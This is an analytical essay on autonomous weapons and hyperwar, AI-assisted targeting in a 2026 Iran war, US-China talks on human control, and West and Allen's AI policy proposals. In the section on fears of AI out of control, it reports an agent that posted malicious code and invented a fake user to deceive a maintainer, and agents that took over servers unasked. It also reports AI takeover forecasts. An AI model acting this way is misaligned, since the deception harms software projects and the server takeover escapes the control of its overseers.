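### Escalation by accident

Deciding in advance how weapons will respond is riskier when both sides do it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagined two swarms operating close to each other. Each has to react to any sign of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may lose its weapons before it can use them. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket launch, so that swarm fires and the other fires back. Even if both swarms follow their instructions perfectly,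 the two countries can be fighting before anyone in either capital has heard about it.

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said there are no good answers yet. Stock exchanges face a milder version of the problem and halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two armies have no authority above them that could halt both.

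The best reason to doubt that armed forces will rush to give up human control is that they value control over their own weapons. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz weighed this motive against the fear of losing to a faster enemy. The desire for control should make armed forces cautious about deploying autonomous weapons where a mistake could start a war, but it is weakest in a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

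Allen and Husain raised the risk of "escalatory reprisals" in 2018 but did not resolve it. They also expected autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, but warned that leaders might find wars easier to justify when they lose machines instead of soldiers. Allen's 2021 strategy for winning makes the escalation problem worse. He wanted American speed to force opponents to shrink their decision loops to zero, until they suffered a moral collapse. An opponent with nuclear weapons could instead automate its response, or strike while it still can.

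### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) calls it the first full-scale American AI war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Maven combines hundreds of data sources and helps staffs find and select targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Lacey puts the total at over 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and says that Maven made targeting five times as fast and that Claude then made it ten times faster again.

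This was certainly an acceleration, but it was not hyperwar in the strict sense if people really chose the targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the war's most notorious strike, so his assurance is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked a given target.

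The pace alone doesn't show whether human approval was a formality. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be far too fast for one officer. But if 50 officers were on duty at all times, each could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how often they refused approval. Bateman and Manson stress that much about the war's automated decisions remains hidden.

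A strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

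These three explanations, which could all be true at once, bear differently on Allen's case. If the intelligence was out of date, the weapon may have hit what its operators aimed at, and the better accuracy that Allen promised early adopters would not have saved anyone. Husain told C4ISRNET that swarms could confirm a target's presence before attacking with limited firepower. That might have helped, but only if commanders had been willing to take the time. Ignoring warnings would be a human failure, though haste makes it more likely. Over-reliance on AI would be the deference that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe.

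Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, criticizes the results of the war as a whole, arguing that strategic air power failed yet again, even with help from AI. More than three months into the war, the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described a situation that only "sort of resembles a ceasefire".

Arquilla is continuing an old argument about whether bombing wins wars, and faster targeting was never likely to settle it. But the war's result does count against Allen's premise that the side that decides and moves faster will generally prevail, because American forces could find and hit targets at a remarkable pace and still didn't gain a clear victory. It is much weaker evidence about a fight between two militaries that both have advanced AI, which is the case that worries Allen most.

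### Ukraine and Allen's later views

Allen has continued to make his argument since 2022, and he thinks events in Ukraine support it. After Ukraine's Spiderweb drone attack on four Russian airfields on June 1, 2025, he said in an interview in Ukrinform's *U.S. General* that the theory of hyperwar was becoming reality. He praised Ukraine for using AI to manage huge amounts of data in the cloud and direct precise fire. Drones alone no longer impressed him as high technology, and he credited Ukrainian inventiveness.

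Allen had given the opening remarks at a Washington event on the same subject in December 2024. The host, the GLOBSEC US Foundation, wrote that Ukraine moves data from drones to firing units "in a nanosecond" with no humans involved, and called this "hyper-warfare." The number isn't meant literally, since light travels only about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. The foundation describes data being transferred and processed automatically, but a person can receive data instantly and still decide whether to shoot. Both its claim and Allen's therefore fit the loose definition of hyperwar much better than the strict one.

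Allen also discussed Ukraine and Iran on Summation's March 17, 2026 podcast, *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan’s future*. According to the episode notes, one topic was why the Ukrainian battlefield is bringing autonomous weapons forward faster than any defense department predicted.

The best evidence for that acceleration is a fairly narrow kind of autonomy. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* singles out terminal guidance, in which a drone uses AI to recognize an object and steer itself through the last part of its flight. In a typical case, a pilot flies the drone by radio and marks a tank on the screen. Russian jamming then cuts the link, but the software tracks the tank and completes the attack. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined earlier, though one that selected its own target would be.

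Here the pilot loses control because the radio link fails, which faster reflexes would not prevent. This could spread autonomy even in slow fighting, where decision speed gives little reason for it. Larger-scale autonomous systems are still mostly a forecast. In TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026), the former director estimates that "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" will begin in four years.

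### What the United States and China said about human control

In arguing for haste, Allen assumes that rivals won't hold back, so his case would be weaker if China were willing to accept limits. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

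US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

Even a written requirement that humans be "involved" would be very easy to meet. An officer who approves every launch would meet it, and so would a base commander who enters three rules in the morning and leaves the battery to fire by itself all day. Neither China nor the United States could tell from outside which arrangement the other was relying on.

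## Turning Point and the rules Allen and West proposed for civilian AI

Allen had less reason to treat human checks as a drawback when he wrote about civilian AI with West, because a minute's delay in deciding on a bank loan does less harm than a minute's delay in battle. *Turning Point* argues that AI could lead to utopia or dystopia, and that the outcome depends mainly on public policy. West called policy "the crucial variable" at Brookings' 2020 webinar *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence*.

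West and Allen begin with a chapter on what AI is. The next five chapters cover health care, education, transport, e-commerce and defense, and the defense chapter restates the case for hyperwar. The final three cover public distrust of technology, ethical safeguards, and how to build responsible AI. Thomas Hemphill summarized the book in 2021 for *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine. He reports that the chapter on distrust draws on Brookings surveys in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with robots and 61 percent of adult internet users said they were unlikely to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

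West's main evidence for the thesis is that governments have dealt with the harms of earlier technologies through laws and regulations. When the webinar's moderator asked whether policy would ever catch up with AI, West said yes, "because it always has". But a late law can leave years of harm, and a government that could act may not. West expected a national privacy law if Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2020. They won all three, but Congress passed no such law in the two years they held them. Inaction is a policy choice too, as West could reply, but counting it as one makes the thesis very hard to refute, since almost any outcome would then count as a result of policy.

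### Common problems and sector problems

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, asked Allen and West on the Brookings Institution podcast whether AI is distinct enough to make policy about. West replied that some problems arise wherever people use AI: bias, loss of privacy, decisions that nobody can explain, safety risks, and the question of who decides. Other problems, he said, need rules written for specific sectors.

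Liability for self-driving cars is his clearest example of a sector problem. After an ordinary crash, a court usually looks for the driver who made a mistake. If software was driving, the fault could lie with the person in the seat, the car's hardware, or software that misread the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and West and Allen listed six parties that might face a lawsuit, including the state and the suburb where it happened. Uber settled with the victim's family, and the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but that outcome gives little guidance for a robotaxi with no driver.

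West concluded that the problem was unclear law rather than the technology, but the two are hard to separate, because a court can't apply even a clear law unless it can find out what the software did.

### What they recommended

The 2018 report made nine recommendations. The table lists them alongside the book's proposals on the same subjects, as described in Hemphill's review, the webinar and the publisher's summary.

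| 2018 report | *Turning Point* (2020) |
|---|---|
| Give researchers more access to data without compromising users' privacy | A national data strategy, and rules on data sharing that go beyond asking users for consent |
| Spend more public money on unclassified AI research | A national "cloud" that gives researchers computing power |
| Promote digital education and prepare workers for AI | Training for people who don't go to college, wider internet access, help for poorer regions, a more diverse tech workforce |
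| Create a federal AI advisory committee | Advisory boards at federal agencies, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress abolished in 1995 |
| Work with state and local officials | More uniform state rules for self-driving vehicles |
| Regulate broad principles rather than specific algorithms | Guiding principles, rules for all industries alongside rules for single sectors, and AI impact assessments |
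| Take complaints of bias seriously | Independent audits, and enforcement of existing discrimination law |
| Maintain human oversight and control | Better mechanisms for oversight and control |
| Penalize malicious uses and promote cybersecurity | Penalties for malicious uses |

The book's biggest addition concerns responsibility for harm. West and Allen wanted lawmakers to define when a company is culpable and to reconsider the legal immunity of digital platforms. They wanted regulators to use existing laws against privacy violations and anticompetitive conduct, and they wanted businesses and individuals to insure themselves against AI risks. They also called for a wider range of people to take part in decisions about AI, for more AI projects that serve the public good, and for democracies to work together on responsible uses.

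The impact assessments borrow from environmental law. Before an organization deployed publicly financed AI that would affect millions of people, it would have to set out the likely social and ethical consequences, such as wrongly refused benefits, and how it might reduce the harm. Like an environmental impact statement, an assessment wouldn't by itself stop a bad project.

For companies, Allen and West adopt six steps from West's 2018 Brookings paper, *How to address AI ethical dilemmas*: hire ethicists, publish an ethics code, set up a review board, keep a record of coding decisions, train staff in ethics, and give injured people a way to seek redress. In an August 2018 survey, between 55 and 67 percent of respondents supported each step.

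### Ethical AI and the sources of bias

Allen uses "ethical AI", "open AI" and "explainable AI" as names for the same goal. He told Wittes that the people an algorithm serves should be able to feel that its makers coded and trained it in an explainable and transparent way, and that the makers should have weighed its ethical, legal and social implications.

This definition combines explainability and fairness, but a system can have one without the other. A lender could publish a one-line rule refusing everyone from a certain neighborhood, which would be explainable but unfair. A neural network that finds tumors equally well in every group of patients might be fair even if nobody can explain how it works. Allen also contrasts the ethical AI that democracies seek with China's use of AI for surveillance. But in the same interview, West's worst example of unethical AI came from the United States,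 where police and courts use records that already reflect discrimination to predict who will commit another crime.

Allen and West attributed bias mainly to training data. Facial recognition trained mostly on white faces works well for white people and badly for others, so West proposed using more representative data. Allen added that the algorithm itself may have no inherent bias. Wittes objected that designers also teach a system to make judgments, and that their preconceptions can get into it before it sees any data. The reply was that in lending, other details can stand in for race or gender even if a bank excludes both. (The transcript attributes this reply to Allen, but it sometimes mixes up the two guests.) The lending example supports much of Wittes's objection, since somebody has to choose which details the software may use.

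Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit a burglary in a given year. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 40 burglars there, against 20 in the second. A model trained to predict arrests will rate the first neighborhood as twice as risky, even if the arrest records are complete and accurate. Collecting more of them won't help, because the error comes from the designer's decision to treat arrests as a measure of crime. Allen might also call this a data problem, because the records don't reflect how people really behaved, but his remedy of fuller data wouldn't fix it.

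The 2018 report contains an even simpler example that supports Wittes's side. A New Orleans school gives poorer applicants priority for up to a third of its places, while most cities favor siblings, the children of school staff, and families who live nearby. The same applications would produce different classes under the two policies, and the difference would not come from flawed data. West and Allen themselves wrote in the report that algorithms "embed ethical considerations and value choices". Their account of bias is right about face recognition but too narrow to apply generally.

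### Annotating the code

West told the interviewer Andy Fitch that AI programs can run to millions of lines, too many for even top professionals to understand. He and Allen therefore wanted programmers to leave notes explaining what they chose at each important decision and why. If the software later hurt someone, outsiders could use these notes to find where it went wrong.

The idea suits rules that people write by hand. For example, a lending program might have a line that subtracts 20 points from anyone who has moved within the past two years. A note beside it might read, "Recent movers defaulted more often in our 2015 data. Effect on renters not checked." A rejected renter's lawyer could use that note as evidence that the lender had not checked how the rule affected renters.

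A neural network has no such line. Its programmers write code that multiplies numbers, compares the result with the right answer, and adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce the error. Much the same code could train a network to judge loans or to recognize cats. If the finished network penalizes people who have moved recently, that pattern is spread across the weights, and nobody made a decision about it that they could have explained in a note. Notes would still be useful for the decisions people do make, such as which data to use and what the network should predict. In the burglary example, a note on the choice of arrests would have made the problem easy to find.

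Other tools reveal more about the system's behavior. A log records the system's inputs, version and outputs, so an investigator can rerun a disputed case with one detail changed. The independent audits that West and Allen also proposed can do this on a large scale. An auditor might submit 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in how long the applicant has lived at an address. If the recent mover does worse in 90 pairs and the settled applicant in only 5, the auditor has found the penalty for moving recently without reading any code. But audits can miss whatever the auditor didn't think to test.

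Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the network. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in a Claude model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. An investigator would like to find and amplify a pattern for "moved recently" in the same way. But researchers can't yet use these methods to fully explain why a large network reached a particular decision.

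### Hemphill's objection

Hemphill thought the book was well researched but that public distrust was deeper than West and Allen acknowledged. He objected that they did not discuss the tech industry's economic power and political influence. He doubted that Americans trust these companies to choose the right people for ethics jobs, and he asked whether executives would treat the safeguards as more than advice. He also cited the growing cost of cybercrime and wanted governments and companies to turn the debate into policy.

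West had already answered part of this in his 2018 paper, where he described technology companies as "digital sovereigns" that set their own rules and wrote that legislation would probably follow if voluntary steps failed. The book also includes measures that a company could not ignore, such as legal liability and enforcement of competition law.

The objection still holds for the ethicists and review boards, because the company picks them and West would have the ethicists report once a year to the company's board of directors. If lawmakers wait for these arrangements to fail before acting, they may learn of the failure only from a lawsuit or a leak. An outside audit is better, as long as the company can't hide the results or replace an auditor who finds something wrong.

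### Fears of AI out of control

When Wittes asked which fears of AI were realistic, one of his guests called the Hollywood idea of a malevolent robot enslaving humanity "vastly overblown" and said people wouldn't have to worry about it for generations. The transcript attributes this answer to Allen, but it was probably West's. In a 2020 question-and-answer session on Reddit, West called Elon Musk's warnings overblown, said he didn't worry about robots enslaving people, and said conscious AI was generations away. The transcript of the August webinar also attributes a similar answer about Hollywood and the Terminator to Allen, but "General Allen" then speaks again to "come in behind this", which makes sense only if West had just spoken.

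At the webinar, Allen spoke mostly about what people might do with AI. He said that in the wrong hands it could push the world toward dystopia. He hoped that democracies could one day agree with China and Russia on voluntary limits, as countries had done for chemical weapons.

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a very different forecast. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he meant AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that even a US president would be powerless to stop them. Speaking as a private citizen, he later put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI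 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

These are expert judgments, and nobody can measure the probability of a takeover, but the advice to leave the worry to later generations looks worse now than when it was given. In Toronto, Christiano gave the example of a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) that the test ran with cyber safeguards off. In July 2026, according to PBS, OpenAI agents took over servers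 at the AI platform Hugging Face without any human asking them to.

Neither incident required a conscious or malevolent machine. West may still be right that consciousness is generations away, but it was a mistake to wait for it. Hinton and Christiano worry that training rewards a system for scoring well, which isn't the same as sharing people's goals.

West told Fitch that people would stay in control if governments took the right actions. Governments could no longer take those actions after a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, so the book's thesis that policy is the crucial variable can hold only before one. If Christiano is right about the timing, governments may have three years or less.

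### What became of three recommendations

The federal government did create an AI advisory committee, but slowly. West and Allen had supported a bill that would have given such a committee 540 days from enactment to report, and they wanted to cut this to 180. That bill did not pass, but the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, required a similar committee. The Commerce Department set it up later that year (ITPro, *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*) and named its members in April 2022 (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*). The committee did not yet exist 180 days after the Act became law, and at 540 days its members had been in place for about ten weeks.

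In January 2025 the committee approved a draft report for the incoming Trump administration with ten priorities, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Its later status is unclear. An undated version of NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* lists no upcoming meetings, but in January 2026 the House Science Committee held a hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), partly to prepare for renewing the Act that created the committee. Agency boards of the kind the book proposed have fared worse. The administration closed an AI advisory committee at the General Services Administration, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*. By July 2026 it had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees of all kinds, according to NPR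 (2026).

In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), which is faster than West and Allen asked for. But both leaders are serving officials, and an outside committee is useful partly because its members can tell the government things its own officials would rather not say.

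In 2018 West and Allen argued that governments should regulate broad principles and set objectives instead of opening up "black boxes". They also said the EU's data protection law put European companies at a serious disadvantage. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, partly matches their advice. It mostly regulates uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and doesn't prescribe the algorithm. But its duties are far more specific than broad principles. Providers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, keep technical records and build in automatic logging.

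The United States began with principles. At the 2020 webinar, Allen praised the first Trump administration's ten principles, which guided agencies but put no direct duties on companies. West told Reddit users that oversight was divided by sector, with the Transportation Department, for instance, responsible for self-driving cars. Principles leave innovators more room, as Allen and West wanted, but someone eventually has to define "fair" precisely enough to test a hiring program against it.

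The section on human oversight in West and Allen's 2018 report covers less than its heading suggests. They cite some engineering guidelines, a proposal that AI should obey existing laws and identify itself as AI, and an experiment that used 1.3 million people's votes to automate ethical choices for self-driving cars. They don't specify who should be able to stop a system, or when. The EU's AI Act does much better by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and shut it down.

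An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). So nobody can yet tell whether these overseers will catch many mistakes.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to assess the impact of their high-impact AI and make sure people can intervene. This is close to what *Turning Point* proposed for publicly financed systems, although agencies can grant themselves waivers and the order doesn't cover private companies. The government also tests AI through a center in the Commerce Department. The White House recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes concern that this could compromise the center's independence.
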